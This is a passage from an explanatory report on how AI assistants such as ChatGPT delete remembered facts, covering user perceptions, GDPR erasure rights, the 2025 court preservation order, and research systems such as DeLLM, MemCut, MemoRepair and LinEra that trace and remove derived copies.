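Interviews suggest why people might overlook the old chats. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users’ Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM’s RAG-based Memory*, spoke to 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. They found four views of how it works:

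- The assistant remembers things only within one conversation.
- Conversations become part of the model's training data.
- The software selects or summarizes what the user has said.
- The user doesn't know.

The last group included an AI researcher who had never used the feature. Someone with the first view would have no reason to look for a fact in old chats after deleting the memory, while someone with the second might think that deleting anything is pointless. But some of those interviewed used older models such as GPT-3.5, so the first view may have been correct for the assistants they knew.

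*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites earlier research in which most users assumed that what they disclosed stayed in one chat. In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users of ChatGPT, most of whom were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. The samples are small, and none of these results shows what share of users expect deleting a memory to delete the chat too. But they are reason enough not to rely on users knowing that saved memories and chat history are separate.

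### Copies and conclusions that users can't see

Separate controls also leave users responsible for deleting copies they can't see, which seems unfair. ChatGPT's memory summary and source list are both incomplete. Jarin and colleagues call remembered information that users can't reach with the deletion controls "internal memory".

A correction may not last either, if the system draws the same conclusion again from the old chats. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT several questions about insulin on behalf of a friend, and the memory summary then describes the user as diabetic. She corrects the summary, but her questions remain in the chat history. She never wrote "I have diabetes", so there is no single message containing the false claim that she can delete. Deleting all the insulin chats might work, but she would lose advice she may still need. She needs ChatGPT to apply the correction whenever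 it reads those chats.

Researchers who study agent memory also treat incomplete deletion as a fault. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works and finds that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it. It lists "deletion propagation" among five properties that a memory system should preserve, and warns that deleted records can survive in records derived from them.

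Because a saved memory comes from a chat, this principle provides a good case for removing the memory when the user deletes the chat. It gives less support for removing the chat when the user deletes the memory, just as throwing away notes on a book is no reason to throw away the book.

### Erasure and correction under European law

People in the European Union have a right to erasure under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A company must erase someone's personal data without undue delay if one of several grounds applies. For example, the company may no longer need the data for the purpose it collected them, or the person may have withdrawn the consent it relied on. Exceptions include data needed for legal claims. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.

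Both rights very probably cover facts an assistant has inferred. Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not that person supplied it. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same term in an earlier law included opinions and assessments, so the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. In 2018 guidelines on profiling, European data protection authorities applied the rights to erasure and correction to both the profile and the data used to create it. A line in a memory summary such as "The user may be unhappy at work" should be covered even if the user never said so.

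Dash and colleagues tried to measure how many saved memories contain such data. They gave GPT-4o the legal definitions and asked it to label the 2,050 entries in their study. It marked 28% as personal data and 7% as belonging to the specially protected categories, such as health or religion. The entries came from 65 of the participants, 54% of whom had at least one entry in the specially protected categories.

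The GDPR probably covers more than the 28%. OpenAI stores even a memory that may look impersonal by itself, such as "The user prefers short answers", in an identifiable person's account. The labels were also imperfect, since human annotators agreed with the model only 74% of the time on average.

The GDPR doesn't prescribe a form for an erasure request, so clicking delete on a saved memory may well count as a request to erase that memory. The click is harder to read as a request to erase the old chats too, because the user has left them in her account and OpenAI still needs them so it can show them to her. If Dana lived in the EU and wanted more erased, she would do better to ask OpenAI in writing to erase everything about her job search, including the chats, the summary and any information derived from them. The company would normally have a month to respond, and it could refuse to erase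 anything to which none of the GDPR's grounds for erasure applied.

Corrections also work differently for saved memories and chats. By September, the saved memory "The user is looking for a new job" is false, so Dana could ask OpenAI to correct it. The March chat is still an accurate record of what she wrote. The court in *Nowak* reasoned that the accuracy of data depends on its purpose. On that view, a wrong answer in an exam script isn't an inaccuracy to be corrected, because the script records what the candidate knew at the time. By the same reasoning, Article 16 wouldn't normally let Dana rewrite the old chat.

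But the GDPR also requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. If OpenAI corrected the summary and its software then restored the false line from the March chat, the company would struggle to argue that it had met this duty. The GDPR leaves the choice of fix to the company. As Xu and colleagues note, it doesn't specify how an assistant should turn conversations into lasting memory.

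### The court order to keep deleted chats

For several months in 2025, many users who deleted a chat could not get OpenAI to erase it permanently. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted it to preserve ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

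On May 13, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

On June 26, District Judge Sidney H. Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge to the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

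The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own software, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover Enterprise or Edu accounts.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on September 26, 2025. The parties agreed to this in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9 in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts linked to web domains the publishers listed, wherever the users were.

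In an update on October 22, OpenAI said it was still storing data from April to September 2025. The period probably begins before the order because chats deleted in April were still awaiting permanent deletion in May. The company said that only a small legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations.

If that is accurate, ChatGPT couldn't draw on the stored copies. A user who had cleared every layer would have kept the fact out of new replies, even though OpenAI still held it. Linking saved memories to chats would not have changed what OpenAI kept, because the order applied to deleted chats regardless of how the user had deleted them. A company can therefore promise that deleting a fact will remove it from the user's account, but not that the company will never have to keep a copy.

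OpenAI didn't say directly whether the order conflicted with the GDPR. It answered that it had to follow the law and that the publishers' demand didn't meet OpenAI's privacy standards.

### Asking the user before deleting

ChatGPT could ask what the user wants at the moment of deletion. A box that asked Dana to choose between "saved memory", "memory summary" and "chat history" would be accurate, but she would have to understand the layers to answer it. It would be easier to choose by result:

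- Remove only this note.
- Stop using this information.
- Remove this information from my account.

The same question would have to appear in the conversation when someone types "forget that", as nearly half of the participants in the FENCE study did. A box that appeared for every deletion would annoy people clearing out dozens of old notes, and they would soon click through it without reading. ChatGPT could let them answer once for the whole batch.

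The last option is that ChatGPT could list the affected chats before deleting anything. Dana would see the March, May and archived chats, open the one with her accounting notes, copy what she needed and then delete all three. If the chats were deleted automatically with the saved memory, she wouldn't know beforehand what she would lose.

The chat that produced a saved memory should be fairly easy to list, at least in the older system. Using ChatGPT data that users had requested under the GDPR, Dash and colleagues could trace each saved memory to the message that triggered it. The exported chats also contained the text that ChatGPT had sent to its memory tool. The May and archived chats would be harder to find. Missing one of them could do harm if Dana thought the list was complete, so ChatGPT should present it as the chats it has found and include a way to search for more.

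Some evidence suggests that showing people this kind of information helps. *Ghost of the past* (2024) describes MemoAnalyzer, a tool that highlights sensitive facts a model could infer from a user's past messages and lets the user edit them. In a five-day trial with 36 people, the tool made participants more aware of private information and better at protecting it, without slowing them down. The trial didn't involve deleting chats, so it doesn't show whether people would carefully read a long list of old conversations.

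FENCE offers another option between keeping and deleting a chat. In its "Protected" state, a conversation stays in the user's history but can't contribute to memory. Of the 15 participants in the study, 12 found FENCE's memory easier to understand than the ordinary version, and 10 rated it higher for trust. It didn't clearly reduce mental effort. However, participants chose their protected subjects in advance, so the study is only indirect evidence for offering this choice at the moment of deletion.

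Xu and colleagues argue that a system should protect too much rather than too little, because the user can always add wrongly excluded information back to memory. This is a good argument for excluding a chat from memory, which the user can reverse, but not for deleting the chat, because OpenAI can't restore a deleted chat.

So when Dana deletes the note, ChatGPT should immediately stop using her job search and show her the chats it has found, with none selected for deletion. Excluding those chats from memory entirely would also exclude her accounting notes. One participant in the FENCE study suggested removing only the sensitive details and keeping the rest of the conversation, which would suit Dana better.

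## How can a system find every copy of a fact?

To carry out the request "Forget that I live in Paris", software has to work out which stored texts to delete. It can search for texts with a similar meaning, or follow records of which texts the model used to write others. Researchers have tried both methods, and both leave some copies behind.

### What the request covers

Even a short request can be hard to apply. Suppose an account contains these four texts:

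| Stored text | Contains "Paris"? | Shows that the user lives there? |
|---|---|---|
| "I live in Paris." | Yes | Yes |
| "My flat in the Marais is too small." | No | Yes |
| "Run along the Seine before eight, when it's quiet." (a reply) | No | Probably |
| "I spent a weekend in Paris in 2019." | Yes | No |

A search for the word "Paris" would find the weekend trip and miss the flat.

According to Ohrimenko, software can match a deletion request to messages by number, exact wording or meaning. A number or an exact quotation leaves little doubt about which message the user means, but she has to find the message first. Matching by meaning is easier for her but may delete messages she wanted to keep. Ohrimenko therefore suggests that the software list the matching messages, give a reason for including each one, and ask her to confirm the deletion.

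Some requests cover many texts that have little in common. "Forget all my financial information" could apply to a salary, a loan and a complaint about the rent. "Forget everything from around June 2024" depends on dates, which a search by meaning may not use. Xie and colleagues found these two types of request the hardest in BEMULA. Only LangMem and the model with the whole conversation in its context ever scored above 30% for forgetting on these requests.

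### Search by meaning

To compare meanings, software uses a separate model that converts each text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Developers train this model to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Ohrimenko used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces 1,536 numbers for each text.

Her software compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

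similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

To get a · b, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. If the two lists are drawn as arrows, ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

In a simplified example where embeddings have only two numbers, "I live in Paris" might be (3, 4) and "My home is in Paris" might be (4, 3). Their similarity would be (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If a request to fix a spreadsheet were (4, −3), its similarity to "I live in Paris" would be 0.

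This method can find a reworded fact, but a text can reveal a fact without resembling it. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 125 such cases. In one, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the user doesn't say so in either message.

When the researchers put the allergy and similar facts directly into the context, GPT-5-mini took them into account in 84.0% of cases. When six memory systems had to find the facts themselves, the best result was 14.4%, although some of them could recall nearly every fact when asked about it directly. Lengthening the embeddings from 384 to 3,072 numbers helped only a little, raising the highest rate at which any of the six systems retrieved the needed fact from 5.6% to 12.0%.

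A search for texts to delete has the same weakness. A search based on "Forget that I'm allergic to nuts" could easily miss a reply recommending meringues instead of macarons. But these rates probably overstate how often this happens, because Li and colleagues deliberately left out pairs that obviously resembled each other. *CUE-Mem* (2026) found a smaller gap with facts that users had only hinted at. The best memory systems averaged 38.5% or 41.9%, depending on the model, compared with about 80% when the model received the right evidence.

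Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how many numbers an embedding needs if a search must be able to return any possible set of k texts out of n:

d ≥ log C(n, k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

Here d is the length of the embedding, and C(n, k) is the number of sets of k texts that can be chosen from n. Every text in the chosen set must score at least 2γ higher than every text outside it. If there are 10,000 messages and 2γ is 0.2, sets of ten messages require an embedding of at least 33 numbers, and sets of 1,000 require at least 1,354.

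A request about one city is far below this limit for an embedding of 1,536 numbers. A request to forget a whole category in a large account could come closer. But the formula covers every possible set of messages, including sets with nothing in common, which people rarely ask to delete. A deletion is more likely to fail because a message containing the fact doesn't resemble the request.

### Where to set the threshold

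A search by meaning gives every stored text a score, so someone has to decide how high a score must be before the software deletes the text. This cutoff is called the threshold. A lower threshold deletes more. (One sentence in Ohrimenko's paper has this the wrong way round, but her results fit only this reading.)

She tested five thresholds on 20 invented people from Persona Facts, a dataset she made. Each person tells the assistant ten things about themselves, such as their job, city or pets, and later asks it to remove one. The software deleted every message that scored above the threshold and gave gpt-4.1-nano the rest of the conversation. The model then answered one question about the deleted fact and three about facts the person wanted to keep.

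At a threshold of 0.8, the system deleted only very close matches, so replies that repeated the fact in other words may have remained. The model still answered about 80% of the questions about deleted facts correctly. At a threshold of 0.4, it answered about 50% correctly.

At 0.2, it fell to 9%, but accuracy on the retained facts also fell, from 100% to 86%. At 0.1, accuracy on the retained facts was only 25.8%. "I live in Paris" and "I have two dogs" may have a low but positive similarity just because both are short statements by someone about their own life.

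A threshold that works for one set of conversations may not suit another. Ohrimenko also tried this method on Deep Memory Retrieval, a set of longer conversations between pairs of people. Accuracy on the deleted facts was 40% at a threshold of 0.8 and 18% at 0.4, compared with 13% for a model that had never seen the conversation. An assistant used by millions of people would have to choose a threshold without knowing which kind of conversation it would search.

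### How DeLLM follows the copies

Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, uses a search to find the messages that match a request, then finds the replies written from them by following a provenance record. It sits between the user and a language model that has no memory of its own, and handles each new message as follows:

1. It compares the message with everything in storage and picks the five most similar texts, leaving out any with a similarity of 0.25 or less.
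2. It gives the model these texts and the new message, and the model writes a reply.
3. It stores the message and the reply.
4. It records a link to the reply from each text that was in the context, including the new message.

When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages and follows their links to get the dependence set, Dep(M), described earlier. It then deletes all of these texts and their links. It doesn't store the deletion request, so "Forget that I live in Paris" doesn't become another copy of the fact.

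The records take up little space, because each reply needs only a few message numbers. Keeping the context small is harder. If DeLLM always included the previous exchange, as most chat assistants do, deleting one message would also delete every later reply, as with the sliding window.

Leaving out the previous exchange can make conversation awkward. If a user writes "Make it shorter", the message barely resembles the letter she wants shortened, so DeLLM might not retrieve the letter. Ohrimenko's tests used separate facts and questions, so they don't show how often this would happen.

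### What DeLLM forgot and remembered

Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with a model that kept the whole conversation and was only asked to forget. She used all 100 people in Persona Facts and the 40 facts from the TOFU dataset about the two fictional authors mentioned earlier. The table shows accuracy on the facts to be deleted, before and after the requests.

| Model and system | Persona Facts, before / after | TOFU, before / after |
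|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano, asked to forget | 100% / 96% | 75% / 70% |
| gpt-4.1-nano with DeLLM | 100% / 2.5% | 95% / 27.5% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, never told | 1% | 32.5% |
| gpt-5-nano, asked to forget | 100% / 98.5% | 89% / 95% |
| gpt-5-nano with DeLLM | 100% / 2.5% | 92.5% / 37.5% |
| gpt-5-nano, never told | 1.7% | 35% |

Models that never received the facts also score high on TOFU. After deletion, DeLLM with gpt-5-nano scored 2.5 points above that level, which is one fact out of 40. Ohrimenko checked the storage by hand and found no text containing the answers, so the model was guessing.

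DeLLM also kept accuracy on the retained facts at or near 100% in Persona Facts. In TOFU, accuracy on the retained facts rose from 83.5% to 89.3% with gpt-4.1-nano and from 76.3% to 85.3% with gpt-5-nano, perhaps because the deleted facts no longer took up places among the five retrieved texts.

DeLLM reduced ordinary recall in Deep Memory Retrieval. With no deletion, gpt-4.1-nano answered 84% of questions correctly when it had the whole conversation and 79% with DeLLM. For gpt-5-nano, the figures were 76% and 69%. Sometimes the answer wasn't in the five texts DeLLM had retrieved. But with the longer TOFU histories, DeLLM did better than a model with the whole history in its context, by 21 points with gpt-4.1-nano and 2 with gpt-5-nano.

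These are good results, but the deletion requests specified which message to remove, so the tests provide little evidence about whether DeLLM could work out what someone means by "Forget where I live".

They also don't show how much the provenance record contributed. The system that deleted by similarity gave the model the whole remaining conversation, while DeLLM gave it at most five texts, so the systems differed in more than the record. A version of DeLLM that deleted only the matching messages would have made a better comparison. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how to follow such dependencies reliably across different memory systems as an open question.

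### Searching for a trail of clues

MemCut, the test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, is much harder. Each of its 456 secrets has about eight clues, spread over about eight sessions. The researchers marked every clue, so they could check which ones a deletion had missed.

For each secret, they also listed every smallest combination of clues that reveals it. There are about 16 combinations per secret, and one clue can belong to several. If X is the set of deleted messages, D the messages that state the secret, and S any of these combinations, deletion succeeds when:

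D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

The software must delete every message that states the secret, plus at least one clue from each combination that reveals it. Deleting three well-chosen clues is enough on average, and no secret requires deleting more than five.

The researchers used each memory system's own search to look for clues. They entered the deletion request as the query and took the 20 highest-ranked messages as candidates. In one version, the software deleted the top ten. In another, a language model read all 20 and chose ten to delete.

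They then measured recovery in two ways. *Native recovery* is how often a model could answer a question about the secret using the system's normal search. *Residual recovery* is how often the same model could answer when given everything that survived from the clues. The table gives the range across four models for the simplest system, which stores each message unchanged.

| What the software deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
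|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91–95% | 100% |
| The messages stating the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| Those and the ten top-ranked candidates | 19–23% | 59–62% |
| Those and ten candidates chosen by a model | 8–11% | 41–46% |

After guided deletion, more than 40% of the secrets could still be worked out from what remained, even though a user who asked the assistant about the secret would usually conclude that it had forgotten. Across all five memory systems in the study, the share that could be recovered was 39–76%.

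*MemAudit* (2026) likewise found that information often remains in a memory system even though its normal search doesn't bring it up. A differently worded question or a better search in a later update could bring it up.

### Why the search missed the clues

The software might have deleted too few messages, chosen the wrong candidates, or never had the right candidates to choose from. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of candidates and deletions for 144 of the secrets. These are the results for one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with the simplest memory system:

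| Candidates found | Messages deleted | Deleted messages that weren't clues | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 52.1% |
| 20 | 20 | 15.5 | 50.7% |
| 60 | 10 | 4.5 | 39.6% |

Deleting all 20 candidates removed about ten more messages that weren't clues and barely reduced recovery. Searching more widely worked better, even though the model still deleted only ten messages. The main problem was that the search missed many clues. With 20 candidates, the simplest system found an average of 4.5 of the roughly eight clues for each secret, and a system called MemoryBank found only three.

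Across all the settings they tried, residual recovery fell by about 13 percentage points for each additional clue deleted:

residual recovery ≈ 13 × (8.2 − k)

Here k is the average number of clues deleted per secret. The line reaches zero only when nearly all the clues are gone, although deleting three could have been enough. The software deleted whatever clues its search found, which often left at least one combination of clues intact.

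For example, a user asks the assistant to forget "that the firm we hired belongs to our CFO's wife". The firm is Arden Advisory, its owner is Nina Shah, and her husband is Ravi Shah, the chief financial officer. To work out the secret, a model needs one clue from each row below. The numbers in brackets show how highly the search ranked each clue for the deletion request.

| What the model has to know | Clues |
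|---|---|
| The company hired Arden | A contract (3); a note that Ravi, the CFO, hired Arden (22) |
| Nina owns Arden | A company filing (14); an engagement letter (53) |
| Nina is married to Ravi | An invitation to a dinner they are hosting (36); a table booked for their anniversary (45) |
| Ravi is the CFO | The note that Ravi, the CFO, hired Arden (22); a staff list (141) |

Deleting both clues in any one row would hide the secret. But the only clues among the first 20 candidates were the contract and the filing, which are in different rows. The software deleted both, and the secret could still be worked out. The search had ranked messages about an Arden Hotel and an Arden Street above some of the clues because those messages shared words with the request.

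With 30 candidates, the list included the note about hiring Arden. Deleting it along with the contract would have been enough, but the model left it, probably because it looked like a routine record. The software deleted both the dinner and the anniversary booking, breaking the connection between Nina and Ravi, only when the list had 50 candidates.

*Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) found similar problems when memory systems answered ordinary questions. Their searches often missed some of the messages needed for an answer, and the systems discarded some of those they did find.

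Zhang and colleagues suggest following names instead of wording. Each clue in the example is directly connected to Ravi, Nina or Arden, so a search for all three could find enough clues within ten candidates. They haven't tested this. The search might also bring in many unrelated messages about a person the user mentions every day.

Even if a search found every clue to who owns Arden, the user might have to delete a contract or an anniversary booking she still needs in order to hide that fact. MemCut doesn't measure how useful the assistant remains after such a deletion.

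### What provenance records cannot see

A provenance record links a message to the texts a model later wrote with that message in its context. Most of the clues in MemCut came before the message that stated the secret, so even a complete record starting from that message wouldn't include them.

A record also wouldn't connect the user's statement about living in Paris with their statement about running by the Seine, because no model wrote either one.

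Splitting long messages into sentences would let DeLLM delete "I live in Paris" without losing a tax question in the same message. But it could also leave more clues that aren't linked to the deleted fact. If the next sentence was "The Seine flooded my street last winter", DeLLM might store it separately and fail to delete it.

Users also repeat what they read in replies. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a run along the Seine, and the user writes a week later, "I did that river run again." The software can record which texts the model received, but not which reply the user had in mind. *Forget the Lineage*, which treats everything in the context as a source, has the same limit. If a user repeats her door code in another message, forgetting the original doesn't remove the second copy.

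Finally, DeLLM's links depend on records of what was in each context. Ohrimenko couldn't use the links on Deep Memory Retrieval because its conversations already existed and had no such records. Without links, DeLLM could delete only the messages that matched the request.

Chats in an existing ChatGPT account may be in the same position. OpenAI can show sources for some replies, but it hasn't said whether it keeps a complete record of the context used for each one. For older chats, software could reconstruct part of that record from the order of the messages, since a reply's context usually includes the earlier messages in the same chat. Dates could show which chats began while a saved memory was in the list.

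But neither order nor dates would show which passages ChatGPT had retrieved from other conversations. To be safe, the software would have to treat every reply since the fact first appeared as a possible copy.

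## How can the copies be removed and kept from returning?

Once the software has a list of affected texts, it has to remove them in the right order, because any copy left in use can spread the fact to a new text. A safe order is:

1. Delete the source message and stop using every derived copy at the same moment.
2. Write new summaries from the texts that remain.
3. Check the new summaries and put them into use.
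4. Clear the old text from search indexes, caches and backups.

Suppose Dana's memory summary includes the line "The user works in accounting and is looking for a new job". The software would remove the whole line, including the harmless part about accounting. It would then use her remaining chats to write a new line, which might say only that she works in accounting.

### Withdrawing and rebuilding

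Saleh and colleagues tested this remedy in AfterDeleteBench. Their software recorded which messages each summary came from. When they deleted a message, the software replaced every summary made from it with a new one written from the remaining messages. The models then recovered none of the secrets, including the codes the software had stored in separate parts.

This result was almost certain because the test had a complete record of sources and the software built each summary by joining messages word for word. A model that writes a new summary in its own words could still infer the fact from a chat that the search missed.

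The model should also write the new summary without the old one in its context. Otherwise, even with an instruction to leave out the job search, it might write "The user has decided to stay at her firm", which reveals that she thought about leaving.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to agents that store summaries, results from other software and instructions for repeating past work. The system withdraws all the affected items before it repairs any of them. When the researchers skipped the withdrawal, the repairs took about half as long, but the agent could use every outdated item until the repairs were finished.

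They also tested six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. After a deletion, these systems left 70% to 90% of the affected items available. MemoRepair left none, which its design guarantees when it has a complete record of where each item came from.

After deletions, rebuilding with MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the items considered for repair in one set of tasks and 5.1% in another. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only 24.6% and 5.5%. In the second set, many items, such as answers calculated from the deleted item, couldn't exist without it. More of a chat summary should be recoverable, because most of its content doesn't depend on a single message.

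Rebuilding also takes computing time, so MemoRepair chooses which items are worth it. It looks for the selection that gives the highest total of:

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system rebuilds item i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the item's value, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how much cost matters. The system can rebuild an item only if it also rebuilds everything that item needs. For example, it can't rewrite a monthly profile until it has rewritten the weekly summaries behind it. Choosing items this way cut the cost of repairs after deletions by almost 40% compared with attempting every repair.

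The weak point is the record of sources. When Zhao and colleagues randomly removed 1% of its links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. When they removed 5%, 61.8% did. So few missing links probably had such a large effect because one lost link can hide a long chain of copies.

### Replaying the work without the fact

Software can redo the work that came after the fact arrived instead of repairing each item. *Forgetting Without Restarting* describes this method for agents. The software logs everything the agent receives and keeps markers it can return to. After a deletion request, it finds where the fact came in, returns to the state just before that, and feeds in the later material without the fact. The model then writes new replies, summaries and plans.

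If a session has T steps and the fact entered at step τ, the software has to repeat:

T − τ + 1 steps

If the user shares the fact at step 15 of a 20-step session, steps 15 through 20 have to be repeated. The first 14 can stay because they would have been the same without it.

The model's cache has to be rolled back to the same point. It stores intermediate results as the model reads its context, so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. The results for later words depend on earlier ones. When the researchers removed only the results for the fact itself, the agent still revealed the fact in up to 93% of cases, and its actions went further astray than if they had deleted nothing.

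Replay removed every leak the researchers tested for and gave the same results as restarting the session without the fact. It recalculated an average of 133 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,235 for a full restart. That comparison overstates the saving, because a restart that reused the unaffected part of the cache recalculated only 202. The remaining saving depended on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the fact. In the main test, half of them were unrelated.

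The most useful result concerns influence rather than words. In 30 scenarios, a user had asked the agent to avoid one of two similar providers and then withdrew that preference. The researchers tried different ways of removing it and watched which provider the agent chose:

| What the researchers did | How often the agent avoided the provider |
|---|---|
| Never gave it the preference | 32% |
| Told it to forget the preference | 100% |
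| Removed the original statement but kept the agent's notes | 80% |
| Replayed the session without the preference | 32% |

The agent did not mention the preference in any of these four runs, so a test that only searched its answers for the deleted fact would have passed them all.

Replay suits an agent in the middle of a task better than an account with years of chats. It can't take back an email the agent has already sent, or show what the user would have typed after a different reply. In Dana's account, the software would have to go back to March and generate new answers to her old questions. She probably wouldn't want the new answers in place of the ones she read and used.

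### Text that stays in the files

Deleting a memory from the assistant's list doesn't necessarily erase it from the disk. *Forget the Lineage* reports a small test of this with mem0. The researchers gave mem0 six messages containing three secrets: a door code, a building manager's name and a vet's confirmation number. Mem0 wrote 11 memories from these messages. The researchers then searched for memories about each secret and deleted all the matches, three in total.

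All three secrets were still in mem0's files after the deletion, even though none of the remaining memories mentioned a secret. One of these files was the history that mem0 keeps of every memory, which includes the text of deleted ones. Another was the database behind its search index. In a longer test with 60 messages, the history file still held six secrets after the researchers deleted 20 memories.

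Databases often leave such traces because they mark the space of a deleted entry as free without overwriting it. Search indexes can leave embeddings behind in a similar way. In another test, the researchers deleted 35 messages in the ordinary way and found the text of all 35 in the raw files. For 26 of them, the leftover embeddings were enough to pick out the right sentence from 100 similar ones.

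These traces matter mainly if someone gets hold of the files, since the assistant doesn't normally read free space on a disk. A history file is riskier because software can restore an old entry from it. Some systems keep old versions on purpose. Kumiho, a memory system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, keeps every version for later inspection but leaves outdated ones out of searches unless someone asks for them. Ding and colleagues point out that a permanent log like this conflicts with deletion, because nobody can erase a fact from a log that can't be changed.

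### Destroying a key instead of finding every copy

Encryption turns text into data that only someone with the right key can read, so destroying the key makes the text unreadable everywhere, including in old backups. But if each text has its own independent key, destroying the key to "My door code is 74200" won't make a summary that repeats the code unreadable.

LinEra, the system introduced in *Forget the Lineage*, ties the keys together. It calculates the key to each derived text from the keys to the texts the model had in its context:

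- key to a source message = F(S, t)
- key to a derived text = H(keys to its sources, F(S, t))

S is a master secret and t is a random label for the text. F and H are functions that nobody can feasibly compute without the secret inputs. To forget a message, LinEra replaces S with a version that works for every label except that message's.

Suppose a user types her door code on Monday. The assistant includes it in a summary that evening and writes a profile from the summary a week later. When she deletes the message, LinEra can no longer calculate the message's key. It needs that key to read the summary, and the summary's key to read the profile, so both become unreadable too, without the software having to find them. Even with a million stored items, a deletion took about nine milliseconds.

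The company must not keep old versions of the master secret, S. Someone with a backup of S from before the deletion could recalculate the keys, and the security proof assumes that this never happens. The researchers suggest keeping S in special hardware, apart from ordinary databases and backups.

### What leaked in the tests

The researchers added 71 secrets, each with a random number and an invented name, to ten long conversations. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, to write memories of the conversations. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and acted as an attacker with all the files and the current keys.

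In one setup, the model summarized a whole session at a time and also read three earlier memories. In the other, it wrote up to three facts from every four messages and read nothing else. The table shows how many of the 71 secrets leaked:

| Deletion method | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 | 70 |
| One key per object | 67 | 69 |
| LinEra, counting only the three most similar texts as sources | 13 | 0 |
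| LinEra, counting everything in the context as a source | 0 | 0 |

The researchers counted a secret as leaked even if a remaining memory only mentioned its subject, such as a door code, without revealing the secret itself. With one key per object and whole sessions, the attacker could read the exact secret in 60 of the 67 cases.

Guessing which texts influenced a summary is risky, as the third row shows. Matching by similarity missed some of the messages the model had used, so the subjects of those messages remained readable. Recording everything in the context removes the need to guess.

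The other methods deleted only the original messages, so much of the difference comes from following the copies rather than from encryption. A system like DeLLM, which follows links to delete derived texts, might also have left few readable memories. LinEra's particular advantage is reaching backups and leftover data that such a system could miss.

LinEra leaves the labels and the links between texts unencrypted, so an attacker can still see that a deleted message existed and how many texts came from it.

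### How much else disappears

LinEra makes a memory unreadable if any of its sources is deleted, even one that contributed nothing. If a memory has f source messages and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the chance that it survives is about:

(1 − p)^f

A memory is lost if any of its f sources is deleted. If each source has a probability p of being deleted, the memory survives with probability (1 − p)ᶠ. If a user deletes 1% of her messages, about 4% of memories with four sources are lost (1 − 0.99⁴), compared with about 63% of those with 100 sources (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

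The measured losses followed this pattern:

| How the model wrote the memories | Average number of sources | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four messages at a time | 3.8 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Whole sessions | 181.5 | 77.2% | 73.0% |

Putting 181.5 into the formula would give a loss of about 84%. The prediction is lower because the researchers applied the formula to each memory and averaged the results. The number of sources varies between memories, and memories written early in a conversation have fewer.

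The session summaries had so many sources because the model read earlier memories when it wrote new ones, and each new memory inherited all the sources of the memories it read. In a run with a smaller model, deleting a single message made an average of 58 derived memories unreadable, out of about 190 per conversation. When the model works on four messages at a time and reads nothing else, deleting one message loses at most three facts.

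Mem0 did poorly on this measure. It shows its model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory, so one deleted message affects many later memories. When the researchers added LinEra to mem0 and deleted the messages containing secrets, only 1 of 11 memories survived in the short test and 3 of 130 in the long one.

### Getting the useful memories back

Losing these memories would make an assistant much less helpful, but most of their content came from messages the user hadn't deleted. The researchers therefore had the model write new memories from what remained. They measured the effect with 1,323 questions, using the F1 score of shared words described earlier. As deletions increased, they left out questions whose answers the user had meant to delete.

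| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| 1% of messages deleted | 13.8% | 30.7% |
| The same, after rebuilding | 27.9% | 31.8% |
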